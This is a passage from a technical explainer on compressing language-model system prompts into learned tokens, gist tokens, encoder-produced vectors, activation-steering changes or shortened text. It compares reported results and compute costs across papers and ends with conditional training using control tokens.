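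One small test combined a compressed prompt about cats with one that called for negative sentiment. Cats appeared in 69% of completions with the cat prompt alone and 23% with both. With the uncompressed prompts, the shares were 60% and 50%.

### Vectors that recite the prompt

One vector can store far more text than these results suggest. *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (Kuratov, Arkhipov et al., 2025) trained single vectors, called memory tokens or memory vectors, to make a frozen model reproduce a given passage. With at least 99% of tokens correct, Llama-3.1-8B reproduced passages of up to 1,568 tokens and Llama-3.2-1B reproduced up to 512. The method also worked on random words, up to 792 tokens with the larger model. The theoretical limit for a vector of 4,096 16-bit numbers is about 3,860 tokens, since the vector holds 65,536 bits and picking one token from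 Llama's vocabulary takes about 17.

However, a model that can recite a prompt doesn't necessarily follow it. *Memory Tokens* (Sastre and Rosá, 2025) got Llama 3.1 8B to reproduce every passage tested, but could not get it to use the stored text for anything else. Dong and colleagues point out that a model given a prompt as text doesn't recite it in response. A vector that triggers recitation must therefore carry an instruction to recite as well as the content, and that instruction interferes when a user asks a question.

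Kuratov and colleagues also found that training from different random starting points produced very different vectors for the same passage. Points on the line between two such vectors did not reproduce the passage perfectly. Many vectors can evidently make the model recite the same passage, and the recitation loss does not favor those that also make it behave as the prompt asks.

### The Behavior-Equivalent Token

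Dong and colleagues' method, the Behavior-Equivalent Token, separates the instruction to recite from the content of the prompt. It first appeared in November 2025, and they presented it at the CIKM conference a year later.

They begin by training a general reconstruction token, *r*, once for each model. The model reads a text X followed by *r*, and training adjusts *r* until the model repeats the text:

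L_r = −Σ_i log P(x_i | X, r, x_<i)

The training data is about 1 GB of varied text, so *r* comes to mean "repeat what came before" for any text. After this training, *r* stays fixed.

Next, they train a token *b* for one particular prompt, using two losses. The reconstruction loss asks the model to reproduce the prompt's tokens s₁ to s_m after reading *b* and *r*:

L_recon = −Σ_j log P(s_j | b, r, s_<j)

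Since *r* already supplies the instruction to repeat, *b* only needs to supply the content. Training also pushes *b* to work in the position that real text normally occupies when *r* is used.

The distillation loss compares the model's predictions after the full prompt with its predictions after *b*:

L_KD = (1/T′) Σ_t KL( softmax(z_t^teacher / τ) ‖ softmax(z_t^student / τ) )

Here z_t stands for the raw scores the model gives to the vocabulary at position *t*, and T′ is the number of answer tokens used. The temperature τ is 2, which flattens both distributions. If the teacher gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, flattening changes them to 0.75 and 0.25, so the less likely token has more influence on training.

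The total loss is 0.1 × L_recon + 0.9 × L_KD. The training loop goes as follows:

1. Set *b* to random numbers.
2. Give the model *b*, *r* and the prompt text, and compute the reconstruction loss.
3. Pick a user query. Have the model read the full prompt and the query, and write an answer.
4. Run the model over that answer again with *b* in place of the prompt, and compute the distillation loss at each token.
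5. Combine the losses with the weights 0.1 and 0.9, and update *b* alone.
6. Repeat from step 2 with another query.

At run time, the operator sends *b* followed by the user's query and no longer needs *r*. Training is off-policy because the prompted teacher writes the answers, and it uses a forward KL loss.

### Results on four models

The main tests use two kinds of prompt. In RoleLLM, each of 95 prompts describes a character and a speaking style, and tells the model not to reveal that it is an AI. GPT-4o compares each answer with a reference answer from GPT-4, and the score is the percentage of comparisons the tested model wins. For the GSM8K mathematics problems, the prompt is a set of worked examples, so only RoleLLM tests a behavioral prompt in the usual sense.

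The table gives win rates for RoleLLM and accuracies for GSM8K, both in percent. Results for methods that involve training are averages over five training runs. The columns differ in what the model read before the query.

| Test and model | No prompt | Full prompt | Behavior-Equivalent Token | Memory token | Soft prompt, 1 vector | Soft prompt, 16 vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoleLLM, Llama-3.2-1B | 17.67 | 47.56 | 46.71 | 0.08 | 31.55 | 13.84 |
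| RoleLLM, Llama-3.2-3B | 41.77 | 65.42 | 66.51 | 18.12 | 36.82 | 28.01 |
| RoleLLM, Llama-3.1-8B | 60.37 | 69.29 | 66.17 | 21.41 | 46.69 | 28.51 |
| RoleLLM, Qwen3-4B | 38.75 | 94.50 | 92.87 | 52.24 | 65.53 | 40.22 |
| GSM8K, Llama-3.2-1B | 42.01 | 43.57 | 42.97 | 2.34 | 31.79 | 41.68 |
| GSM8K, Llama-3.2-3B | 70.19 | 74.32 | 74.37 | 2.98 | 59.80 | 65.35 |
| GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B | 73.67 | 81.98 | 81.71 | 2.46 | 74.24 | 73.62 |
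| GSM8K, Qwen3-4B | 69.97 | 82.42 | 83.15 | 64.15 | 78.34 | 79.77 |

On Llama-3.1-8B, the memory token scores 2.46 on GSM8K, compared with 81.98 for the full prompt and 73.67 for no prompt. The token is trained only to recite the prompt, and it lowers the score because it disrupts abilities the model already had. On the smallest model, Dong and colleagues saw it produce loops of repeated phrases.

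The Behavior-Equivalent Token averages 98.9% of the full prompt's score. This percentage sometimes overstates the token's effect, since the 1-billion-parameter Llama reaches 96% of its full-prompt score on GSM8K with no prompt. A stricter measure is how much of the gap between the no-prompt and full-prompt scores the token closes. The role-play results are more informative because the prompt makes a bigger difference there. On role-play, the token stays within about three points of the full prompt on all four models.

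When a second judge, Qwen3-30B, scored the same role-play test for Llama-3.1-8B, the full prompt won 84.00% of comparisons and the token won 73.05%, a gap of 11 points compared with 3 under the first judge. Changing the judge made little difference to the gap for the other three models. The claim that one token preserves nearly everything is therefore weakest for Llama-3.1-8B, the largest model tested.

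The highest compression ratios come from a third test, on dialogue from the Harry Potter books, where one token replaced prompts containing up to six example dialogues (about 4,500 tokens). The test measured perplexity, which is lower when the model assigns the reference text a higher probability. Replacing four examples (about 3,000 tokens) with one token gave a perplexity of 18.24, while two examples in plain text gave 26.12. The token probably did better because its training used queries from the same dataset. Perplexity doesn't measure whether the model followed any particular instruction.

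### Which part of the training does the work

Dong and colleagues trained versions of the token with different parts of the method removed. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Training signal | RoleLLM | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction with *r* only | 19.45 | 2.45 |
| Distillation only | 55.12 | 76.64 |
| Distillation and memory-token recitation | 51.05 | 73.87 |
| Labelled answers and reconstruction with *r* | 42.00 | 78.01 |
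| Distillation and reconstruction with *r* | 66.17 | 81.71 |

Distillation accounts for most of the token's performance, and reconstruction alone is useless. But adding reconstruction with *r* to distillation raised the role-play score by 11 to 21 points and the mathematics score by 2 to 5 across the four models. Without it, the distilled token on Llama-3.1-8B did worse at role-play than the model with no prompt.

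One likely reason is that the distillation loss trains only the behavior that the training queries bring out, while the reconstruction loss covers every token of the prompt at every step. A rule that no query triggers would therefore still leave some trace in the vector. The experiments don't test this explanation directly, and the trace might not be enough to make the model follow the rule.

The reconstruction token also makes training more reliable than memory-token recitation does. On GSM8K with Llama-3.2-1B, five runs that combined distillation with memory-token recitation scored 6.98, 7.20, 19.03, 34.95 and 41.09, while five runs of the full method all scored between 42.68 and 43.14. A single run with recitation could therefore produce either an acceptable token or a useless one.

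The exact weighting matters less. Results were good whenever distillation had a weight of about 0.5 or more, and fell toward the results of the memory token as the weight approached zero.

### When the training cost pays back

Training one Behavior-Equivalent Token takes about 3,894.5 TFLOPs (trillions of arithmetic operations). A request takes 9.4 TFLOPs with the full prompt and 1.3 with the token. The token therefore saves 8.1 TFLOPs per request, which makes up for the compute used to train it after about 481 requests. This excludes the training of *r*, which takes much more compute but serves every prompt on the same model.

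The comparison assumes that the server reprocesses the whole prompt for every request. A server that caches the prompt avoids most of that work, so the token saves only the computation of attending to the prompt's stored vectors. For a 3-billion-parameter Llama with 28 layers and 3,072 numbers per embedding, attending to 1,584 cached positions takes roughly 4 × 3,072 × 28 × 1,584 operations per new token, or about 0.55 billion. A request with 230 tokens of query and answer would save about 0.13 TFLOPs. If training took the same amount of compute as before, the savings would match it after about 31,000 requests. A busy service could still handle that many in a day, but the saving would be small.

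The prompts were also short by current standards, averaging about 337 tokens for RoleLLM and 1,584 for GSM8K, compared with roughly 20,000 for Claude Code's system prompt. Without caching, using the learned token cut the wait for the first word of an answer by 10–23% on RoleLLM and 28–59% on GSM8K. For Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, the wait fell from about 90 milliseconds to 40.

### Learning a token from definitions

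A token can be learned from written definitions of a behavior rather than from a finished prompt. *Concept Tokens* (Sastre and Rosá, 2026) replaces every mention of the behavior's name in a set of definitions with a new token, then trains that token's embedding until the frozen model predicts the definitions well. The training uses no user queries and no examples of the behavior.

The operator uses the finished token like a word in an ordinary sentence, so the system prompt can tell the model to use or avoid the technique the token names. When a token replaces an entire prompt, there is no obvious way to tell the model to avoid what the token stands for.

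One test used recasting, a teaching technique in which the tutor repeats a learner's sentence in corrected form without pointing out the mistake. GPT-5 wrote eight definitions of the technique, and Llama 3.1 8B responded as the tutor to 306 answers by schoolchildren, 215 of which contained errors.

| Instruction in the system prompt | Recasts an answer with errors | Corrects an answer without errors |
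|---|---|---|
| No mention of corrections | 23.3% | 7.7% |
| Use "recasting" (the ordinary word) | 16.7% | 70.3% |
| Use "recasting", with all eight definitions | 94.0% | 90.1% |
| Use the concept token | 62.3% | 53.8% |
| Do not use the concept token | 20.5% | 2.2% |

The token had a clear effect in both directions. It was much weaker than the full definitions at producing recasts, but it interfered less with the rest of the prompt. The tutor was also supposed to ask follow-up questions, and it did so 98% of the time with the token and 63% of the time with the definitions. An operator who wants one behavior among several may prefer the token's weaker effect.

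A second token, for hallucinations, shows that a token can match a prompt's average scores without reproducing its behavior on individual questions. Telling the model not to hallucinate, with the token in place of the word, cut false answers from 28.7% to 21.9% on 1,000 trivia questions. It also cut correct answers from 25.1% to 17.6%, because the model declined to answer more often. Putting the full definitions in the prompt gave nearly identical averages, but the two versions often disagreed on individual questions, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.35 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

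Concept tokens work best for things the model already knows. With a token trained on the Wikipedia article about the Eiffel Tower, the model answered factual questions correctly. A token for an invented tower in Montevideo captured the general idea of a famous landmark there, but the model made up names, dates and heights that contradicted the training text. For behavioral prompts, concept tokens are probably safer for storing a general manner, such as politeness, than a company's own prices or deadlines.

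Other methods, such as steering tokens and neologism learning, also train new input vectors on a frozen model. Developers train steering tokens to work in combination. In neologism learning, people ask the model what its new word means.

### Changing activations instead of the input

In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) store a prompt's effect as changes to the model's activations, the numbers its layers compute for each token. To measure the effect at each token, they run the model over the same response with and without the prompt and subtract one set of activations from the other.

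Earlier methods for steering activations usually add the same vector everywhere. Heyman and Vandeputte found that a prompt's effect is very uneven. With a prompt for sycophancy, it was strong at sentence boundaries and at points where the answer could turn sycophantic or not, and almost absent at many other tokens. Their method, Prompt Steering Replacement, lets the strength vary:

new activation = A + α · max(0, A · w + b) · z

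A is the activation at that token and z is the direction of the change. The vector w and the bias b (not the token *b*) determine how strongly the change applies. If A · w + b is negative, the activation stays the same, and if the sum is 2.5, the software adds 2.5αz to the activation. The operator can adjust the strength through α without retraining, and can restore the original model by no longer adding the vectors. The method needs about 262,000 trained parameters when applied at every layer of an 8-billion-parameter Llama.

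Training minimizes the squared difference between these activations and the prompted ones, using only responses where the prompt worked. For the persona tests, a judge model removed responses that lacked the requested trait or were incoherent. Training only on successful responses lets the trained version outperform its prompt.

At equal coherence, the all-layer version scored higher than prompting on three personality traits in all three models. The margin was about one point for the two Llama models and 12 points for Qwen2.5-7B. Prompting did better on exact format instructions. On Gemma-2-9B, the prompted model followed 85.7% of them, compared with 71.9% for the best version of the method. Some of these instructions contain a number, such as how many sections to write, and one direction per layer cannot represent which number the user asked for. For several other types of instruction,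 training barely brought the activations closer to the prompted ones.

According to the conference summary of *Steer Like the LLM*, the method is limited to single instructions and can't yet replace a full system prompt. The Behavior-Equivalent Token has come closer to replacing one in tests, while Prompt Steering Replacement gives the operator a strength setting and a record of where in the answer the change applies.

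### Choices when training a token

**Number of tokens.** One vector is a reasonable starting point for a model with several billion parameters. Lester and colleagues found that most of their smaller models needed more than one, and that using more than 20 brought little improvement at any model size. Wingate and colleagues found that adding vectors always brought the predictions closer to the prompted model's. But Dong and colleagues found that 16-vector soft prompts did worse at role-play than single-vector ones on every model. Those soft prompts were trained on labelled answers, and the extra vectors may have made them overfit more. If a single distilled token loses specific rules, it is worth trying more vectors and testing those rules again to see whether they helped.

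**Initialization.** Lester and colleagues got better results on smaller models when they started from the embeddings of real words instead of random numbers. The difference disappeared at 11 billion parameters. The Behavior-Equivalent Token starts from random numbers, and its results were consistent across the five runs on the smallest Llama model, so having a good loss seems to matter more than where training starts.

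**Source of queries.** Dong and colleagues report that 100 to 180 user queries, without labelled answers, are enough to train a token. Their queries came from the same datasets as the test questions, so a deployed token could do worse on unfamiliar requests. With 150 queries, a rule that applies to one request in a hundred would come up once or twice. An operator should add queries that trigger each rare rule, along with similar queries where the rule doesn't apply.

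The token can be trained on answers from the teacher, which is the prompted model, or on gold answers, which are reference answers from people or a stronger model. Training on the teacher's answers generally worked better, probably because they are closer to what the student would write anyway. The exception was Llama-3.2-1B, whose own answers were so weak that gold answers were more reliable. If the teacher sometimes breaks its prompt, the operator can use the filter from Prompt Steering Replacement to discard those answers before training.

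The finished vector works only with the model that produced it, and the operator needs a server that accepts vectors as well as text as input. Switching to a new model means training both *r* and *b* again. Editing one line of the prompt requires only a new *b*, but that still has to be trained and tested.

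## Training a compressor that works on any prompt

Each learned token needs its own training run. As a rough guide to the compute such runs can take, *End-to-End Context Compression at Scale* (Li, McLeish and colleagues, 2026) reports that training a cache for one set of documents with Cartridges, the method of Eyuboglu and colleagues, takes about 30 minutes on eight H100 GPUs for an 8-billion-parameter model.

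The alternative is to train a compressor, a model that reads any prompt and produces a short substitute for it in one pass. Training takes a lot of compute but is done only once, and compressing a new prompt then takes little more compute than reading it. The substitute is less accurate because it isn't tuned to the particular prompt, and the compressor may do badly on prompts unlike its training data.

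### From one prompt to many

For a single prompt *t*, context distillation minimizes

E_x [ KL( p(y | t, x) ‖ p_t(y | x) ) ]

where x is the user's input, y is the answer, p is the model that reads the prompt, and p_t is a student trained for that prompt alone. A thousand prompts would need a thousand students.

Mu and colleagues replace the separate students with one function, G, which turns a prompt into a few cached activations. They then average the loss over a whole distribution T of prompts:

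E_{t∼T, x} [ KL( p(y | t, x) ‖ p_G(y | G(t), x) ) ]

All prompts share the trained parameters, so the model has to learn a general way of compressing instructions. For a new prompt, it computes G(t) without further training.

In practice, minimizing this loss amounts to ordinary fine-tuning. The KL divergence is the average, over the teacher's answers, of log p(y | t, x) − log p_G(y | G(t), x). The first term doesn't depend on G, so minimizing the loss means making the teacher's answers as probable as possible for a model given the compressed prompt G(t) instead of t. Mu and colleagues used about 130,000 examples with answers written by versions of GPT-3, so GPT-3 was the teacher.

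### How the mask forces compression

The language model itself serves as G. The developer adds a gist token to the vocabulary, places it between the prompt and the user's input, and changes the attention mask. The table shows the mask for a two-token prompt ("Reply French"), one gist token, a two-token input ("Good morning") and one token of the answer ("Bonjour"). Each row shows which tokens one token may attend to.

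| Token | Reply | French | Gist | Good | morning | Bonjour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply | yes | – | – | – | – | – |
| French | yes | yes | – | – | – | – |
| Gist | yes | yes | yes | – | – | – |
| Good | **no** | **no** | yes | yes | – | – |
| morning | **no** | **no** | yes | yes | yes | – |
| Bonjour | **no** | **no** | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The dashes mark positions later in the text, which an ordinary language model can't attend to anyway. Gisting adds only the six cells marked "no". These stop the input and the answer from attending to the prompt directly, so information from the prompt can reach them only through the gist token.

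In the first layer, the gist token's key and value come from its embedding, which is the same for every prompt. But its query can match the keys of "Reply" and "French", so its output from that layer contains information about them. From the second layer on, its keys and values depend on the prompt, and "Bonjour" can attend to them. If they don't contain the information that the answer should be in French, the model gives "Bonjour" a low probability, and training adjusts the weights to raise it. After training, the server runs the prompt and gist token once, saves the gist token's keys and values, and discards the rest.

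The change takes about ten lines of code and requires no extra training if a developer already plans to do instruction fine-tuning. But the training alters the model's weights, so the saved activations work only with the specially trained model.

### What gist tokens kept and lost

Mu and colleagues compared each gist model with a control that had the same training but no mask, so it could read the full prompt. ChatGPT judged which answer was better, and a win rate of 50% means the two were equally good. These are the results for LLaMA-7B with a single gist token:

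| Test prompts | Win rate with gist token | Win rate with no prompt | Answers identical to the control's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen in training | 48.6% | 31.5% | nearly 50% |
| Unseen, from the same source | 49.7% | 25.4% | 20–25% |
| Written by people | 45.8% | 22.2% | about 10% |

The compressor clearly generalizes to new prompts of a familiar kind, but does a little worse on less familiar ones. Human raters who compared answers to 100 of the human-written prompts preferred the gist model 52.3% of the time. Raters preferred the gist version of FLAN-T5-XXL, an 11-billion-parameter model of a different design, 40.6% of the time.

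The falling share of identical answers shows that a win rate is a poor measure of fidelity, since two answers can be equally good while following different rules. But the 10% figure probably overstates the loss from compression, because the gist model and the control were trained separately and would sometimes have worded their answers differently even with the same prompt.

Two kinds of failure stood out. In the first, the gist token lost exact wording. One prompt asked for a news category from a fixed list that included "Arts & Culture", and the gist model output "Culture". A program that expects one of the listed labels would reject that answer. In the second, the gist model repeated itself. When prompted for an example of an automatic table of contents, it produced the same heading command for hundreds of tokens, while the control gave a short, correct answer. Mu and colleagues suggest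 that more careful sampling could prevent the repetition, but it can't recover wording that the gist token never stored.

The training prompts averaged about 20 tokens and the human-written ones about 26, so "26 times compression" meant replacing roughly one sentence with one token. Gisting saved only 0.11% of operations and 1% of the time per step compared with ordinary caching, because there was so little text to remove. The often-quoted saving of 40% is relative to a server that caches nothing. Storage is a better argument for gisting, since a server could keep up to 26 times as many prompts in the same space. The experiments don't show that a gist token can hold a system prompt of several thousand tokens, and adding more gist tokens (up to ten) didn't improve results even on these short prompts.

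### Encoders that write input vectors

Later compressors handle longer text, often without changing the main model's weights. A second model, the encoder, reads the text and outputs a short sequence of vectors. The main model, called the decoder, reads those vectors in place of word embeddings and responds to the user.

Ge, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Autoencoder for Context Compression in a Large Language Model*, build the encoder by attaching a LoRA adapter to a copy of the decoder. Their method, ICAE, appends 128 memory tokens to a text of up to 512 tokens and passes the encoder's outputs at those positions to the frozen decoder. Pretraining combines two losses:

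Reconstruction: −log P(c | m)

Continuation: −log P(o | m)

Here m is the row of compressed vectors, c is the original text, and o is the text that came after it. A special token marks when the decoder should reconstruct c. Weighting the two losses about equally gave the best results. A second training stage uses 240,000 examples in which the decoder responds to a question or request about the compressed text.

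After pretraining, ICAE could restore ordinary 512-token passages almost perfectly, scoring 99.3 out of 100 for overlapping word sequences. On random tokens it scored 0.2. Evidently the vectors don't store the text word for word, and the decoder fills in the rest using patterns learned from ordinary language. The mistakes fit this explanation. For example, ICAE restored "The results prove" as "The experimental evidence proves". Such a change would be harmless in a summary, but a behavioral prompt may depend on the difference between "must" and "should".

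Compression also made responses somewhat worse. GPT-4 compared responses from a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model using 128 vectors with responses from the same model reading the full text. The compressed version won 19.6% of comparisons and lost 45.4%. With 256 vectors, about twofold compression, wins and losses were nearly equal.

*Pretraining Context Compressor for Large Language Models with Embedding-Based Memory* (Dai, Lian and colleagues, 2025) separates the encoder from the decoder so that the encoder can be much smaller. Its method, PCC, uses a small network called a converter to translate the encoder's vectors into a form the decoder can use. PCC is trained with the same two losses, weighted equally. It splits long texts into 256-token segments and uses special tokens to mark where each segment's vectors begin and end.

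In PCC, quality falls as compression increases. On four question-answering datasets, Llama-3-8B had an average F1 score (a measure of overlap with the correct answer) of 66.3 with the full text and 19.8 without it. With the smaller encoder, it scored 61.8 at 4 times compression, 49.0 at 16 times and 25.9 at 256 times. The compressed text therefore kept about 90%, 63% and 13% of the improvement that the full text gave.

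*ARC-Encoder* (Pilchen, Grave and Perez, 2025) shortens text by averaging the queries of neighboring tokens in the encoder's last attention layer, usually in groups of four or eight, so a longer prompt gets more vectors. ICAE and PCC instead attach a fixed number of memory tokens to each piece of text. One ARC-Encoder can also serve several decoders, with about 15 million extra parameters for each. Sharing it between a Mistral and a Llama model lowered scores by less than one point on average. Adding a third decoder later, without retraining the encoder, worked less well. OLMo-7B averaged 33.6 with compressed text and 39.6 with plain text.

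### Reconstruction is a weak guide to behavior

All three encoders are trained partly by reconstructing text. When Pilchen and colleagues used reconstruction alone, the decoder tended to repeat the whole text instead of using it. Average scores were 37.5 with reconstruction alone, 39.8 with continuation alone and about 41.5 with a mixture. Dong and colleagues had the same problem with single learned tokens.

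*Autoencoding-Free Context Compression for LLMs via Contextual Semantic Anchors* (2025) raises the further objection that reconstruction treats every token as equally important. Dropping "not" from "do not share prices" reverses the rule, but adds no more to the loss than dropping any other equally predictable word.

A larger encoder can reconstruct text better overall but preserve facts less accurately. *When Less is More* (2026) trained encoders of 0.6 to 90 billion parameters and used questions to test for two errors: replacing an unusual fact with a familiar one (a white strawberry becomes a red one) and changing who did what ("Alice hit Bob" becomes "Bob hit Alice"). At 16 times compression, moving from a 3-billion to a 90-billion-parameter Llama encoder raised the reconstruction score from 0.81 to 0.86, but lowered accuracy on the unusual facts from 0.82 to 0.65 and on the relations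 from 0.83 to 0.60. Encoders of around 3 to 4 billion parameters were the most reliable.

Dai and colleagues found that their larger encoder usually did better, but they compared only two sizes, the larger with 8 billion parameters, so the results are compatible. For an operator, the risk is greatest where a rule differs from common practice. If most shops allow 30 days for returns and the prompt says 10, a large encoder might change the 10 to 30. The study tested facts and relations in passages, so applying its findings to behavioral rules is still a guess.

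Few of these experiments compress behavioral prompts. The closest is PCC's test on Harry Potter dialogue, which compressed example conversations. PCC, which had been fine-tuned on similar dialogue, got a perplexity of 19.6 at 4 times compression, better than the 27.7 of a model that read the full examples but had not been fine-tuned. A language model fine-tuned on the same data as PCC scored 24.4 without examples and 17.4 with them in plain text, so the compressed examples gave roughly 70% of the benefit of the full ones. At 16 times compression, PCC scored 32.5, worse than the fine-tuned model with no examples.

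The largest recent project also leaves the question open, because in its long-document tests the researchers compressed the documents but kept the instructions as plain text. Li, McLeish and colleagues trained a 0.6-billion-parameter encoder and a 4-billion-parameter decoder together on nearly 400 billion tokens for each compression ratio. In early experiments, freezing the decoder or training it with LoRA gave substantially worse results. That is a drawback for operators who want to leave their model unchanged, although the retrained decoder behaved much like the original on ordinary text.

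Their system can also recover detail lost in compression. The decoder reads a compressed version of the whole input and can call a tool that returns the original text of any 1,024-token segment. This greatly improved its ability to find specific facts. A model with a compressed rulebook could look up exact wording in the same way, if it recognizes when a rule applies.

*Bridging the Memorization-Utilization Gap* (2026) instead uses reinforcement learning to teach models to reconstruct relevant details while they answer. At 16 times compression, models with 7 and 32 billion parameters recovered over 98% of full-text question-answering performance, but the sequence the decoder has to process was only about 5.3 times shorter in the current version.

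### Separate tokens for instructions and passages

Instructions and reference passages influence an answer differently, so a compressor might benefit from storing them separately. *Say More with Less* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tests this with Gist-COCO, which adds a trained encoder to a frozen FLAN-T5 model. One group of gist tokens stores the instruction and another stores the retrieved passages. Training minimizes the KL divergence between the model's predictions with the gist tokens and its predictions with the full text.

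Separating the tokens by purpose helped only slightly when the total number of tokens was equal. FLAN-T5-large answered 32.0% of the factual questions in PopQA correctly with ten tokens for each purpose, and 30.9% with 20 shared tokens. On instructions, the score for word overlap with reference answers was 26.3 with ten dedicated tokens and 26.5 with 20 shared tokens. An operator could still prefer separate groups for practical reasons, such as being able to replace the passages without changing the instructions.

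Gist-COCO can't provide that kind of reuse as designed, because its encoder reads the user's input along with the prompt. The server therefore has to compute new gist tokens for every question. When Li, Liu and colleagues had the model turn its gist tokens into words, the result was often the answer itself. In those cases, the encoder had carried out the instruction instead of compressing it. For example, the gist tokens for an instruction to classify a headline about a new iPhone by topic were turned into the word "technology".

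### A disposable adapter for a single prompt

*Latent Context Compilation*, published in February 2026 by Li, Zhou and Xu (2026), in *Latent Context Compilation*, goes back to training on one text at a time, but borrows the mask from gisting. The researchers argue that a compressor trained once will miss details in unfamiliar texts. Their method has four steps:

1. Place a row of buffer tokens after the text, and use a mask so that queries and answers can attend to the buffer tokens but not to the text.
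2. Add a small LoRA adapter to the model while it reads the text and computes the buffer tokens' activations.
3. Switch the adapter off, have the original model answer from the buffer tokens alone, and train the adapter to shrink the KL divergence from the answers the model would give with the full text.
4. Save the buffer tokens' keys and values, and delete the adapter.

The saved cache works with any copy of the original model. Switching the adapter off in step 3 prevents it from storing information that would be lost when the adapter is removed. In a version that kept the adapter on while answering, the score on a conversational reading test fell from 3.29 to 2.46 out of 5, and removing the adapter afterwards brought it close to zero.

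Half of the training data asks the model to repeat the text, and the other half consists of unrelated requests from a public dataset. None of it asks questions about the text. Without the unrelated requests, the score on the reading test fell to almost zero, which is further evidence that reconstruction alone doesn't produce usable vectors.

At 16 times compression, Llama-3.1-8B scored 4.08 on questions about invented stories, compared with 4.36 with the full text and 0.40 without it. Li, Zhou and Xu used only five texts from each public dataset, and they tested only passages, not behavioral prompts. A behavioral prompt might suit the method well, because a rule about tone or format also affects the answers to unrelated requests. Those requests would then train the behavior directly instead of just protecting the model's general abilities.

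### Predicting an adapter from the prompt

A hypernetwork is a network whose output is used as the weights of another network. Mu and colleagues describe gisting this way because the model reads an instruction and outputs activations that work much like trained parameters. They compare it to HyperTuning, which predicts such activations from examples of a task instead of an instruction.

The same idea could produce a LoRA adapter. A hypernetwork H would read the prompt *t* and output a change to the weights θ, and training would minimize

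E_{t∼T, x} [ KL( p_θ(y | t, x) ‖ p_{θ+H(t)}(y | x) ) ]

This is the gisting loss with an adapter in place of the gist tokens. An edited prompt would need one pass through H instead of a new round of distillation, and the adapter's effect wouldn't compete with a growing conversation for attention.

However, an adapter is much larger than a gist token. In LLaMA-7B, one gist token has 32 × 2 × 4,096 cached numbers, or about 262,000. A rank-8 adapter on two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices in each of the 32 layers has about 4.2 million, 16 times as many. The server would also have to apply a different adapter for each prompt, which Li, Zhou and Xu consider a serious obstacle to handling many users at once. In their experiments, two methods that stored passages in temporary weights scored lower on SQuAD than the model with no passage. Those methods trained their weights on each passage, so a good hypernetwork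 might still do better, but the result suggests that exact details are hard to store in temporary weights.

### Deleting words instead

The LLMLingua family of methods shortens a prompt by removing words. LLMLingua-2 uses a small model to rank tokens by importance and keeps as many as the operator's target length allows. For example, "Do not give a refund after 30 days unless a manager has approved it" might become "not refund after 30 days unless manager approved". Cache eviction applies a similar idea to stored keys and values.

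A person can still follow the shortened prompt, and a standard text comparison will show exactly which words are gone. A reviewer could then restore a missing "not" or "unless manager approved". The output is ordinary text, so it also works with hosted models that don't accept vectors.

Deleting words can't compress a prompt as far as vectors can. Mu and colleagues tried reducing each instruction to a single keyword, so a request for a letter asking for a higher salary became "salary". On unseen prompts, this won 29.3% of comparisons, barely more than the 25.4% with no instruction. At milder rates the evidence varies. Dai and colleagues measured an average F1 of 52.7 for LLMLingua-2 at 4 times compression, about nine points below their small encoder, although deletion did better on one of the four datasets. Li, Zhou and Xu kept 20% of the text, and deletion scored 0.55 out of 5 on SQuAD,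 below the 0.80 for no text at all. Pilchen and colleagues found that even halving the text cut Llama's translation score from 32.8 to 13.6, so deletion looks unsuitable for prompts that contain exact phrases.

*PoC* (2026) pairs LLMLingua-2 with a small model that predicts how well the main model will perform on the shortened text. Such a tool could help an operator decide how much to delete, if its predictions accounted for the prompt's rules.

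### Choosing by length, reuse and rate of change

It is usually best to keep a prompt of a few hundred tokens as text and cache it, because compression can save very little and any compressor could lose a rule.

A long prompt justifies its own training run if many requests share it and it rarely changes. Developers can fit a learned token or a set of buffer tokens to that prompt, then test the result on the prompt's rules before release.

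A trained compressor is most useful when there are many prompts or they change often. Suppose a company runs Llama 3.2 3B for 10,000 customers, each with a 2,000-token prompt. At 112 KiB per token, the cache for all the prompts takes up about 2.1 TiB. 16x compression reduces this to about 134 GiB, and updating a customer's prompt takes one pass through the encoder. The results for passages suggest that 4x compression would be a safer starting point. The operator should check that the compressor's training data included instructions of similar length and style.

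Compressing a long prompt that will be used only once is worthwhile only if it takes less time than it saves. A small encoder can be fast enough for very long texts, but a training run can't. If a hosted model accepts only text, the options are to delete parts of the prompt or rewrite it by hand.

Developers can also compress only part of a prompt. Background information and example conversations can go through the encoder, while prohibitions, exact limits and required phrases stay in plain text, where people can still read and edit them.

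## Labelling training text with control tokens

Unlike the methods described so far, control tokens get their meaning from labelled training text. Conditional training, the standard way to teach them, has six steps:

1. Choose a property to control, such as whether text is offensive.
2. Split the training documents into segments (sentences or lines of code), and have an automatic labeller score each one.
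3. Set a threshold for the score.
4. Put a good tag before each segment that meets the threshold, and a bad tag before each one that doesn't.
5. Train the model on everything, tags included, with the usual next-token loss.
6. At run time, start the reply after a good tag, and set the probability of the bad tag to zero so that the model can't switch to it.

Deleting the bad segments would be simpler, but the model would lose whatever else they could teach it.

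### Tags from sources, then from scores

Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *CTRL*, trained a 1.63-billion-parameter model on 140 GB of text, with a code for the source at the start of every training sequence. The loss is the ordinary one with the code *c* added to the context:

L = −Σ_i log p(x_i | x_<i, c)

Given the opening words "A knife", the model wrote a scene with a scream when the code was for horror stories, and praise for a sharp kitchen tool when the code was for product reviews. The labels took almost no work to produce because the data already included website names, forum names and star ratings. Part of the data also included each page's web address, which let the model write text to match invented addresses that specified a topic or a date. Because each code corresponds to a known part of the training data, the model can also estimate which source a passage most resembles.

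A text's source is only a rough guide to the behavior it contains, since a friendly forum can still contain insults. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) instead used automatic scores to tag individual sentences or lines. This worked much better than tagging whole documents.

### What the good tag selects

Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, gives the distribution that conditional training aims for:

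p(text | good) ∝ p(text) × p(good | text)

The first factor is the text's ordinary probability, and the second is the probability that the labeller calls it good. Suppose two replies have ordinary probabilities of 0.03 and 0.01, and the labeller would call them good with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.95. The products are 0.003 and 0.0095, so the second reply goes from a third as likely as the first to about three times as likely.

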